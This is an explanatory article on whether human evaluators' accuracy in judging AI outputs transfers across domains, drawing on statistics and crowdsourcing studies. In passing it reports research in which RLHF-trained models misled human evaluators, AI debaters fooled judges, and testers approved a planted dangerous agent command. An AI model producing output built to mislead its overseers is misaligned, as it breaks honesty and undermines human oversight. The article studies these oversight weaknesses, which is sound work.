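# Does human evaluator accuracy generalize across domains in AI oversight?

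## What it means for an evaluator's accuracy to carry over

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems produce and do. Software does part of this work, but people still mark answers as right or wrong, choose between competing responses, and review the code and commands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own. An evaluator is any person who judges AI outputs in one of these ways. Some evaluators are right more often than others, and the same evaluator can judge medical answers well and legal answers poorly. A laboratory that tests its evaluators in one area and uses them in another therefore needs to know how well the test results predict their accuracy in the new area.

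### The jobs evaluators do

The simplest job is labelling, where the evaluator reads one item and gives it a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited ten engineering and computer science students for a task of this kind. Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model solved a given programming problem.

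In comparison work, the evaluator sees two responses to the same request and says which is better. Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to predict what people prefer and then trains the main model to score well on those predictions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA from over 6,400 annotators. The annotators either chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both responses, and they explained their choice in a sentence or two.

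Debate is meant for cases where the evaluator cannot check the answer directly. Two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges could not. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, they were right 74% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied debate to disputed factual claims, on which human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

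Evaluators of AI agents also approve or refuse actions before the agent takes them, or accept finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support an automatic replacement for human approval, so it had an interest in a low refusal rate, though the testers knew they were being evaluated.

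### What counts as another domain

A domain is a set of items that require the same knowledge or skill. For example, answers to medical questions form one domain and Python programs another. Domains differ most obviously in subject, but they can differ in other ways too.

The kind of task matters too. A doctor who can spot a wrong dose in a written answer may still struggle to judge a debate about that dose, because the debate also requires weighing two skilled advocates against each other. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to run a single command. These rates don't measure accuracy, since nobody counted how many plans deserved rejection, but they suggest that people scrutinize different forms of the same work to different degrees.

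Domains can also differ in who or what produced the work. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, did so 13% of the time in the same role. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on who argued for the wrong answer, even though the subject and the task were the same.

An evaluator's accuracy on one version of a model may not carry over to the next. The students working for Wen and colleagues misjudged 31.3% of the programs that a model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards, the latter little better than a coin toss. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to the training behind this result. It found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming problems and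 capped the length of the model's programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. The critics did not repeat the human study. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does not change the finding that the students judged the later version less accurately.

### Accuracy and agreement

Ground truth is an answer established independently of the evaluators. For the students' programs, it came from unit tests, which are short automatic checks that run a program and compare its output with the correct output. Accuracy is the share of an evaluator's judgements that match ground truth. A student who judges 50 programs and matches the tests on 35 has an accuracy of 70%. Agreement is how often evaluators give the same judgement. Evaluators can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when three students all pass a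 program that fails its tests.

Studies often report agreement instead of accuracy because agreement is easier to measure. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), which followed crowd workers over long periods, counted a worker's answer as correct when a majority of other workers accepted it. That may be harmless for describing everyday pictures, but it is risky for harder material. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows this with 1,600 machine-written news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other four, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' average was between 0.006 and 0.072. The data don't show which panel was right, but if a laboratory had picked a crowdworker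 for agreeing with the crowd, that person's ratings would have been close to useless by the experts' standard.

High agreement can also come from how a project cleans its data. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, after keeping the three most similar ratings of each item and discarding items where even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to build a training set, but the resulting agreement is a poor guide to how often any one annotator was right.

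Projects often can measure evaluators' accuracy with gold questions, which are items with a known answer mixed in as a test. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that when the system's designers write the answers, scoring annotators against them measures how well the annotators reproduce the designers' views. Whether it also measures accuracy depends on how the designers got their answers, and some questions, such as which of two poems is more pleasing, have no right answer. Even carefully prepared answers contain errors. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' own ratings of the official answers to estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5% on their questions, so their 84% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

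### Level, rank order and training

Accuracy can carry over between domains in three senses. The level carries over if evaluators are as accurate, on average, in the new domain as in the old one. Rank order carries over if the better evaluators in the old domain are also the better ones in the new domain. Training carries over if practice or teaching in one domain raises accuracy in another. Results can differ widely depending on which sense is used.

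| Evaluator | Medical answers | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% |
| Ben | 70% | 70% |
| Cleo | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Average accuracy falls by ten points from medicine to law, entirely because Ana's accuracy falls by 30. Ben and Cleo are as accurate in law as in medicine, so the bottom row alone can't show whether legal answers are harder for everyone. Ana also goes from being the best evaluator in medicine to the worst in law. If all three had lost 20 points instead, the average would have fallen further, to 56.7%, but Ana would still have been well ahead. The size of the fall in average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the evaluators' rank order has changed.

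Evidence on the level of accuracy is the easiest to find. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions from nine sources to more than 420 people without specialist training. The majority answer was correct on 83.3% of a deception-detection set called Hidden Agenda, 61.1% of questions about long texts, 44.3% of graduate-level science questions and 12.5% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert academic problems. Guessing works better on the sets that are multiple choice than on those that are not, but this can't explain a gap of 70 points. The level of accuracy therefore does not carry over across domains like these. These group results don't show whether the people who did best on one set also did best on another.

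The table also doesn't show whether training in one domain improves accuracy in another. To find out, someone would have to teach Ben to judge medical answers, test him again on law, and compare him with a similar person who had no lessons. Improvement within a domain is easier to show. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed Python code from an AI agent, some of which had silent defects, meaning errors that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects in a first round and, after seeing how their solutions had performed, 18 of 35 in a second. They had become better at reviewing short Python functions, but this result doesn't show whether they would also read a contract more carefully.

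Evidence that a gain in accuracy carries over is much weaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as transfer. But the reported p-value for this second rise is 1.0, so the data provide no statistical evidence that it was more than chance.

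### Three things that could carry over

If Ana is good at judging medical answers, how well we should expect her to judge legal answers depends on why she is good. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) attributes differences between crowd workers to "inherent competence, training, or effort". Similarly, possible explanations for Ana's accuracy are diligence, general judgement and domain knowledge.

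Diligence is the willingness to read the whole item, look things up and keep doing so when nobody is watching. It isn't tied to a particular subject, so it should carry over to other domains. If diligence explained all of Ana's 20-point lead, and if it improved accuracy as much in law as in medicine, she would score around 90% on the legal answers while Ben and Cleo stayed at 70%.

General judgement is the ability to weigh evidence, notice when a conclusion does not follow, and know how sure to be. If it explains Ana's accuracy, she should stay ahead in the table, just as she would if diligence explained it. But general judgement should vary less than diligence with pay, boredom and fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, and it seems unlikely that their judgement declined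 that much in an afternoon.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject, such as which drugs interact or what a statute requires. If Ana's lead comes from domain knowledge, it should disappear in law, where she would be 70% accurate, like the others.

None of the three alone produces the 60% in the table. Domain knowledge comes closest, since it explains why Ana lost her lead, but it doesn't explain why she scored ten points below Ben and Cleo. They may know a little law, or Ana may be slightly weaker in general and her medical knowledge made up for it on the medical test. The gap could also be chance. If the legal test had only 20 questions, ten points is a difference of two questions. Telling these explanations apart would take many more than three people and two domains, and a way to split the variation in scores among people, domains and the particular pairing of the two.

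Real evaluators probably draw on all three. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that domain knowledge helps. Experience with AI agents, which might be expected to help people check them in any domain, made no detectable difference. Diligence also mattered, but selecting for it looks difficult. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. Some apparent diligence may therefore be temporary effort that would not carry over even to the next item.

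The sources also bear on training. Lessons in pharmacology should do nothing for Ben's legal work. Lessons in how to check a citation might.

### The bet on rank order

A laboratory that screens people on one test and then uses them everywhere is assuming that their ranking will hold in other domains. If everyone's accuracy falls in a new domain, the laboratory can compensate by collecting more judgements on each item or trusting each one less. It cannot easily compensate if the ranking reverses. Suppose it screens Ana, Ben and Cleo on medical answers and gives the legal work to the top scorer, who turns out to be 60% accurate on it. Choosing one of the three at random would have given 66.7% accuracy on average, so the screening cost money and made the result worse.

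Standard RLHF takes a related risk by treating all feedback as equally good. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers who were each reliable on a different part of a task. When the training method sent each question to the teacher best placed to answer it, rather than to a random one, the score of a simulated walking robot rose from 259 to 890. Daniels-Koch and Freedman built the specialisms into the simulation and told the method who the specialist was. The experiment therefore shows how much ignoring expertise would hurt performance if people specialised like this, but it doesn't test whether they do.

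Wang and colleagues chose evaluators for their qualifications in each domain rather than assuming that accuracy would carry over between domains. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in each foreign language. These requirements are the safer choice if accuracy depends mainly on domain knowledge, but otherwise they needlessly exclude good generalists.

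Only one of these studies directly tested whether accuracy on one task carries over to another, and its results were mixed. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) screened crowd workers on one of two labelling tasks and then had them work on either. Workers who had passed the test for the other task were still more accurate than workers who had passed no test, which is encouraging for a laboratory that uses a single screening test. Workers with the "Masters" qualification, a general mark of quality, were more accurate on one task than workers who had passed that task's own test, but on the other task they were the least accurate of all the groups.

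## How to measure whether skill in one domain predicts skill in another

In the earlier example, Ana scored 90% in medicine and 60% in law, while Ben and Cleo scored 70% in both. To predict how Ana would do in a third domain, a laboratory has to work out how much of her scores came from her overall skill, how much from the subject and how much from luck.

### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians write a person's score in a domain as a sum of five parts:

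*score = overall mean + person effect + domain effect + evaluator-by-domain interaction + chance error*

The person effect is how far an evaluator's average accuracy across all domains lies above or below everyone else's. The domain effect is how much easier or harder a domain is for everybody. The evaluator-by-domain interaction is how much better or worse one evaluator does in one domain than those two effects would predict, such as a doctor's advantage on medical answers. Chance error is luck on the particular questions asked.

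The six scores in the example average 71.7%. Ana's own average is 75%, so her person effect is +3.3 points, and medicine is 5 points easier than average. Adding these predicts that Ana will score 80% in medicine, and the same calculation predicts 70% in law. She scored ten points above the prediction in medicine and ten points below it in law. Each gap combines interaction and chance error, which we can't separate with only one score per domain. A second set of medical questions would help, because Ana's advantage should recur if it reflects real skill in medicine rather than luck.

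Unless the third domain closely resembles medicine or law, only the person effect helps predict Ana's accuracy there. Researchers compare the person and interaction effects by their variance, the square of the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). The cross-domain correlation is the correlation between evaluators' accuracy in one domain and their accuracy in another. If people's true accuracy varies equally in both domains, and domain-specific skill in one is unrelated to domain-specific skill in the other, this correlation equals the person variance divided by the sum of the person and interaction variances. A correlation of 0.6 then means that overall skill accounts for 60% of the variance in people's true accuracy within a domain, and interaction for the other 40%.

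Cronbach and colleagues set out a general method for estimating these variances in 1972, which they called generalizability theory. A researcher first tests people on several items in each of several domains and estimates the variance of each part. The estimates then go into a formula that predicts how well a planned test would rank people on overall skill. In the notation of Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adapted to domains, it is:

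*Eρ² = σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(interaction)/D + σ²(error)/(D × N)]*

σ² is variance, D is the number of domains in the test, and N is the number of items in each domain. The result ranges from 0 to 1. Adding items per domain shrinks only the last term, so even a very long test in a single domain does not reduce the interaction term.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using simulated scores from language models rating learners' written requests. When one model rated the same texts repeatedly with one prompt, the agreement coefficient was 0.93. It fell to 0.74 once the calculation treated other suitable prompts and models as sources of error. Five ratings from the same model and prompt raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the figures illustrate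 the arithmetic and are not measurements of real models. The same arithmetic applies to a person who performs consistently when judging medical answers but has never judged anything else.

Real tests of people often have a large interaction. Peh and colleagues cite research on performance assessment, in which students carry out tasks instead of answering short questions. This research shows that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. Because the evidence comes from education, it gives a reason to expect interaction among evaluators but no estimate of its size.

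### Level noise and pattern noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized a similar division in *Noise*, their 2021 book on why professionals disagree. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein give the example of two judges sentencing the same ten defendants. One judge may be harsher on average, which is level noise. The judges may also rank the ten cases differently, because one is hard on repeat offenders and the other on people who hurt the vulnerable. This is pattern noise, often the largest kind. Occasion noise occurs when the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day.

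Pattern noise is an interaction between a judge and a case, much like the interaction between an evaluator and a domain. But level noise measures differences in severity, so it isn't the same as the person effect in accuracy. A prison sentence has no ground truth, so the harsher judge isn't necessarily less accurate. Evaluators can also differ in severity and still have the same accuracy score.

Studies also define pattern noise differently. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found both level and pattern noise among people labelling test questions for AI systems, enough to move estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Its adjusted measure of pattern noise is based on how unevenly disagreement is spread across the questions. If annotators disagreed equally on every question, the measure would be zero,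 even if each had a very different pattern of answers, so it can't be used to estimate the interaction.

Occasion noise can be large too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then did it all again weeks or months later. Although the expert had invented the labels, chance-corrected agreement between the two rounds of labeling was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study had one expert and no right answers, so it shows only that such drift can happen. But if a laboratory tests an evaluator on medicine on a good day and on law on a bad one, this kind of drift will look like a difference between domains.

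### Why short tests hide carry-over

Suppose evaluators' true accuracy averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so that about two thirds of them lie between 0.62 and 0.78. The variance of their true accuracy is 0.08², or 0.0064. On a 25-item test, scores also vary by chance, and someone who is right 70% of the time might easily get 15 or 20 items right. The variance due to chance is 0.70 × 0.30 / 25 = 0.0084, which is more than the variance in true accuracy.

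Test reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Here it is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0084), or about 0.43. When both tests have this reliability, the observed correlation between them is 0.43 times the true correlation, so a true correlation of 0.6 appears as about 0.26.

| Items per domain | Chance variance | Test reliability | How a true correlation of 0.6 appears |
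|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0084 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.00105 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

A laboratory might test its evaluators on 25 items in each of two domains and find a correlation of 0.26 between the two sets of scores. In this example, 57% of the variance in scores would be chance, 26% overall skill and 17% the interaction between evaluator and domain. The laboratory might well conclude that skill hardly carries over, because chance lowers the correlation.

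Spreading a test across domains makes it better for finding good generalists. With the same figures, the generalizability coefficient is 0.52 for 200 items from one domain and 0.74 for 25 items from each of eight domains. But for a laboratory that only needs medical answers judged, 200 medical items are better, because Ana's gift for medicine is part of what it wants to measure.

Researchers can also correct the observed correlation for the unreliability of the tests, which they call the correction for attenuation:

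*estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)*

In the example, dividing 0.26 by 0.43 recovers the correlation of 0.6. But the correction magnifies errors. With 50 evaluators, an observed correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.50. The correction widens this to −0.05 to 1.16, which includes both zero and impossible values above 1. An error in the estimated test reliability can also change the result a lot. If a researcher put it at 0.30 instead of 0.43, the corrected correlation would be 0.87. The corrected figure describes people's true accuracy, but a laboratory choosing evaluators has only their test scores.

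In visual recognition, the correlation between two individual tests can be much lower than the correlation between the abilities they measure. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* reports that two tests with different objects and tasks typically correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, describe a general ability that correlates perfectly between familiar objects, such as birds and planes, and unfamiliar ones. This perfect correlation is between what several tests in each group have in common, after a statistical model has removed what is peculiar to each test. A single test score would still be a poor predictor of performance on another test. Averaging helps quickly, though, since the combined score on two tests correlates at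 about 0.8 with the general ability as measured by six.

### What else distorts the correlation

Careless participants can raise the correlation. Suppose 90 careful evaluators have the accuracy described above, but their skill in one domain is unrelated to their skill in the other. Ten more people click at random on yes-or-no questions, so they are right half the time in both domains. The correlation in true accuracy is 0.38 across all 100 people, though it is zero among the careful ones. The higher figure is correct in one sense, because diligence does carry over between domains in this group. But once the laboratory has removed the ten clickers, it can't use a test in one domain to predict the remaining evaluators' accuracy in the other.

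Screening, by contrast, lowers the correlation. If the correlation is 0.6 among all applicants and a laboratory hires only the better half in the first domain, the correlation among those it hires falls to about 0.41. The people hired differ less in first-domain skill, so other factors explain more of the variation in their second-domain skill. A study of existing staff can therefore make the laboratory's screening test look less useful than it was.

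Scoring people against the majority vote can also push the correlation up, because it measures agreement. If most evaluators make the same mistake on 20% of the items, someone who judges every item correctly will score 80%, while someone who shares the mistake will score 100%. If the same mistake is common in several domains, the scores will correlate across them. Kishore built such a mistake into the simulation by making the model raters favour longer texts. Their average ratings still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters, and the bias appeared only when Kishore tested directly for the effect of length. People who prefer long answers in medicine may prefer them in law too, and a laboratory that scored them by majority vote could mistake this shared preference for skill.

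### Sensitivity and criterion

Even with ground truth, accuracy combines two different qualities. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates them. Sensitivity is how well a person tells bad outputs from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before rejecting an output. Both come from two rates. H is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects, and F is the share of good outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejects:

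*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A person with a negative c rejects readily, and one with a positive c tends to accept.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected (H) | 84% | 50% |
| Good outputs rejected (F) | 50% | 16% |
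| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Accuracy when half of the outputs are bad | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy when a tenth are bad | 53% | 81% |
| Accuracy when nine tenths are bad | 81% | 53% |

Suppose a strict evaluator and a lenient one are equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones. If they move from a domain where most outputs are bad to one where most are good, the strict evaluator drops from first to second in accuracy. A variance decomposition would record this as evaluator-by-domain interaction, although neither person's skill or strictness has changed. Researchers who compare accuracy across domains should therefore keep the share of bad outputs the same, or report sensitivity and criterion separately.

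The strict evaluator is less accurate but may still be the better choice. When a tenth of the outputs are bad, for every 100 outputs the strict evaluator misses 1.6 bad ones and wrongly rejects 45 good ones, while the lenient evaluator misses 5 and wrongly rejects about 14. The laboratory is better off with the strict evaluator if one miss does more harm than about nine wrong rejections.

Peh and colleagues recommend this analysis for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, and they warn that a test which counts only the errors caught gives higher scores to people who are more suspicious. The 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people refused harmless commands. They may have failed to recognise the danger, or they may simply have been used to approving. Tests with few planted errors need an adjustment because H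 is more likely to be 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The usual adjustment is to add half to the number of errors caught and one to the number planted, so that catching four out of four counts as 90%.

### Which of the two is a stable habit?

The criterion seems more likely to be a stable habit, because a cautious person could be cautious in any domain, whereas telling good legal answers from bad ones requires some knowledge of law.

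Memory research gives this idea some support. In a recognition test, people study a list and later say whether each item is old or new. Kantner and Lindsay (2012), in *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait*, found that some people consistently need more evidence than others before they call an item old, even when the material changes. *Response bias in recognition memory as a stable cognitive trait* reported seven experiments, which included two tests given ten minutes apart. The amount of evidence each person needed was substantially consistent between those two tests.

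People also differ in how far they change their criterion when they have a reason to. *Who gives a criterion shift?* encouraged such changes through instructions, payoffs and the proportion of each kind of item. Some people adjusted well and others not at all, and these differences were consistent across a memory task and a visual detection task. *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion* also found that how far people shifted in a memory task predicted how far they shifted in a visual one. If evaluators behave the same way, telling them to be stricter with dangerous commands will work on only some of them, and a test in another domain could help identify which ones.

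The clearest comparison of sensitivity and criterion is in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (Benwell, Mohr and colleagues, 2022). In this study, 473 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and which of two countries had more people. Sensitivity correlated at 0.26 between the tasks. The criterion correlated at 0.06, which is no more than chance could produce, but it measured a preference for the left or right option, which has little to do with caution. The tendency to report high or low confidence correlated at 0.52.

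The correlation of 0.26 for sensitivity matches the result of the 25-item tests in the worked example, where the true correlation was 0.6, but the true correlation here is probably lower. Each task had about 140 trials. In the worked example, tests of that length would have a reliability of about 0.81, so the correction would raise 0.26 only to 0.32. This estimate is rough because Benwell and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of accuracy, and the two tasks had different amounts of measurement noise. Counting dots and knowing populations are also less alike than most pairs of domains in AI oversight.

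Habits of responding, such as confidence and readiness to say "old", seem to carry over between domains at least as well as accuracy does. All of this evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, but it still gives AI labs a reason to be careful with an evaluator who catches many errors in one domain, because the evaluator's strictness may carry over to the next domain without the accuracy.

### Do workers differ in the first place?

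Skill can carry over from one domain to another only if people really differ in skill within a domain. *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) checked for such differences in seven sets of yes-or-no labels with known correct answers. Crowd workers had judged such things as the mood of tweets and whether a photograph showed a certain kind of bird. The study excluded an eighth set because the correct answers were available only for items on which every worker had agreed, which would have made everyone look perfect.

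Burrell and Schoenebeck tested whether some workers were better than others, as the paper's *Supplementary Material* describes. For each of the two possible correct answers, they ranked the workers by the share they got right and measured the gap between the better and worse halves. They then shuffled the workers' names among the responses 999 times, measuring the gap each time. If all workers were equally good, the real gap should be similar to the shuffled ones.

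In 11 of the 14 comparisons, the real gap was larger than chance could plausibly explain. The result was very clear for the bird photographs, where all 39 workers labelled all 108 photographs. For one of the two answers, the better half led by 38 percentage points, compared with about 9 after shuffling. The three exceptions were in the tweets, in a set about the order of events and in a set about the relevance of web pages. For one answer in the web-page set, the better half led by 39 points, but shuffling typically produced a lead of 43. The 722 workers had given an average of only 15 responses each to items of that kind, so luck alone could produce a large lead. Burrell and Schoenebeck suggest that in the three exceptions the workers may have done too few tasks for real differences to show.

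Workers therefore differ in accuracy, but in most of the sets the best were not much more accurate than a typical worker. Many of those with perfect scores had probably been lucky, and the researchers call their apparent skill "an illusion of chance and sparse data". The bird photographs were again an exception, with a distinct group of experts. On 27 of the 108 photographs, most experts were right and most other workers were wrong. On ten of those 27, a vote among all the workers would not have produced the right answer, so scoring by majority would have marked the experts' correct answers as wrong.

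Workers' accuracy also depended heavily on what the correct answer was. The typical worker's accuracy differed by 41 points between the two kinds of bird photograph, and by 38 points for the tweets. Differences in strictness would produce such gaps, but so would one kind of item being harder. Dawid and Skene's model of annotators' errors allows for such gaps by giving each worker a separate accuracy for each correct answer.

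### A study that would answer the question

Burrell and Schoenebeck analysed each set of labels separately, so their results can't show whether a worker who was good at labelling tweets was also good at labelling birds. To show this, a study would need to test the same people in several domains, against ground truth that does not depend on their votes. Forecasting tournaments come close, since the same people predict many kinds of events and their predictions can be checked against what happened, but forecasters often choose their own questions.

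The domains should differ only in subject. If the kind of task, the AI model or the share of bad outputs also differed, that could change how evaluators rank against each other. Every evaluator should see both good and bad outputs so that researchers can calculate sensitivity (how well someone tells good outputs from bad) and criterion (how readily they call an output bad). Researchers should recruit people without screening them for accuracy and identify careless participants by something other than their scores, such as time spent on each item. They can then report the correlation with and without the careless group.

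Each person should also take each domain's test in two halves on different days. The correlation between the halves shows how repeatable the scores are, including day-to-day variation, and researchers can use it to correct the correlation between domains. If people took all the tests in one sitting, those who were tired that day would score lower in every domain regardless of their skill.

Using two different tasks in each domain would also help separate domain knowledge from general ability, as *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* describes. When people with musical experience took several tests of reading musical notation, their scores remained correlated even after researchers removed the effect of general recognition ability. If scores on two medical tasks are still correlated after controlling for general ability, the remaining correlation suggests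 that both tasks draw on medical knowledge.

Testing more people can make up for short tests when the aim is to estimate the correlation, but not when a laboratory has to decide whether to trust one particular evaluator. With the spread of accuracy in the worked example, 100 people judging 200 items in each domain would estimate a true correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.17 either way. Dividing the same number of judgements among 500 people, each judging 40 items per domain, would reduce the margin to about 0.14. Both margins assume that the researchers know the test reliability well.

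Even the shorter version would take a lot of time. Wen and colleagues gave students ten minutes to check each program. At that pace, 40 items in each of four domains would take nearly 27 hours per person, and more than 13,000 hours for 500 people.

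## Diligence and the evidence from crowd workers

Crowd work is closer than most jobs to the study described above, because the same people do many kinds of small task and the requesters who post the tasks often know some of the answers. Much of the research uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people label pictures, categorize texts or fill in surveys for small payments. The tasks rarely need special knowledge and nobody watches the workers, so if diligence carries over between domains, we should see it here.

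### The same workers on three tasks

Jung and Lease (2013), in *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization*, analysed commercial records of 443 Mechanical Turk workers on three text-processing tasks. The records contain scores for 206 workers on the first task, 384 on the second and 167 on the third, with average accuracies of 68%, 60% and 49%. Workers' accuracy correlated at 0.545 to 0.719 between pairs of tasks, well above the 0.26 that Benwell and colleagues found between counting dots and comparing populations.

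The correlation was stronger among the better workers. The best were fairly accurate on both of the tasks being compared, but among weaker workers, a poor score on one task was a weak guide to the score on the other. Jung and Lease call the workers with low, unrelated scores "spammers", though they include people who were tired or had weak English as well as people who didn't try.

There are several reasons not to apply these correlations directly to AI oversight. The paper does not identify the tasks, and three kinds of text processing may have more in common than medicine and law. The workers also chose their own tasks and could leave any they found hard. The analysis then dropped anyone who had done fewer than ten items of a task, which removed more than half of the workers on each one. The requester also admitted only workers with high approval ratings. Screening of this kind usually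 lowers a correlation, as do short tests. The true correlation for these tasks could therefore be higher than reported, though it could be much lower for less similar tasks.

### Predicting accuracy on a new task

Jung and Lease wanted to know whether a requester could use past scores to choose workers for a new task. They used matrix factorization, which online shops use to recommend products. The method starts with a table that has a row for each worker and a column for each task. Each cell holds the worker's accuracy on that task, measured against known answers, or is empty if the worker hasn't done it.

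The method then gives every worker a short list of numbers, *w*, and every task a list of the same length, *t*. To predict a worker's accuracy on a task, it multiplies the two lists together item by item and adds up the results:

*predicted accuracy = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …*

Suppose Ana's numbers are 1.0 and 0.5. For a task with the numbers 0.6 and 0.4, her predicted accuracy is 0.6 + 0.2 = 80%. For a task with 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 60%. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. A computer finds them by changing them in small steps to make this total as small as possible:

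*E = ½ Σ (actual − predicted)² + ½λ Σ w² + ½λ Σ t²*

The first sum covers only the filled cells. The other two penalize large numbers, which makes the method less likely to fit noise in the data, and λ (0.01 here) sets the strength of the penalty. When the total stops falling, the method uses the lists to fill in the empty cells. The requester can then send the task to the workers with the highest predictions.

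The length of the lists matters for carry-over because one positive number per task and one per worker would force the workers into the same order on every task, as if there were no evaluator-by-domain interaction. Longer lists allow the order to change. Here each list had three numbers and there were three tasks, so the model could reproduce any such table exactly. Only the penalty protected against fitting noise.

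The main test used the 54 workers who had completed all three tasks. Their scores correlated at about 0.65 on average. For each task, each method picked the ten workers it predicted would do best.

| Method of choosing ten workers | Average accuracy of the ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.6% |
| Average score on the other tasks | 78.6% |
| The same, weighted by similarity between tasks | 79.3% |
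| Matrix factorization | 92.6% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that accuracy carried over between tasks, since people were chosen using only their scores on the other tasks. This gained ten points over choosing at random. Matrix factorization gained 24, but it can estimate a task's parameters only from people who have already done that task, so a laboratory opening a new domain would still have to test some of its evaluators there first.

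Even the best method was much better at finding a good group than at predicting any one person's score. Its predictions for individual workers had a typical error of 21 percentage points, compared with 28 for the simple average. Jung and Lease also tested the methods only on old records, and they point out that real workers might refuse tasks a requester assigned to them, or do them less well than tasks they had chosen.

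### Selecting workers and training them

In *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave everyone in a group the same yes-or-no questions about pictures, which avoided the problem of self-selected tasks. One group of 27 volunteers answered 20 questions each on elephants, clownfish and planes, and then 60 on petunias. A group of 35 answered questions on Peruvian lilies, red foxes and English marigolds, and then on Lenten roses.

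| Earlier domain | Main visual clue | New domain | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | Size | Petunias | 0.50 |
| Clownfish | Colour and shape | Petunias | 0.69 |
| Elephants | Colour and shape | Petunias | 0.65 |
| Peruvian lilies | Colour | Lenten roses | 0.23 |
| Red foxes | Shape | Lenten roses | 0.10 |
| English marigolds | Shape | Lenten roses | 0.68 |

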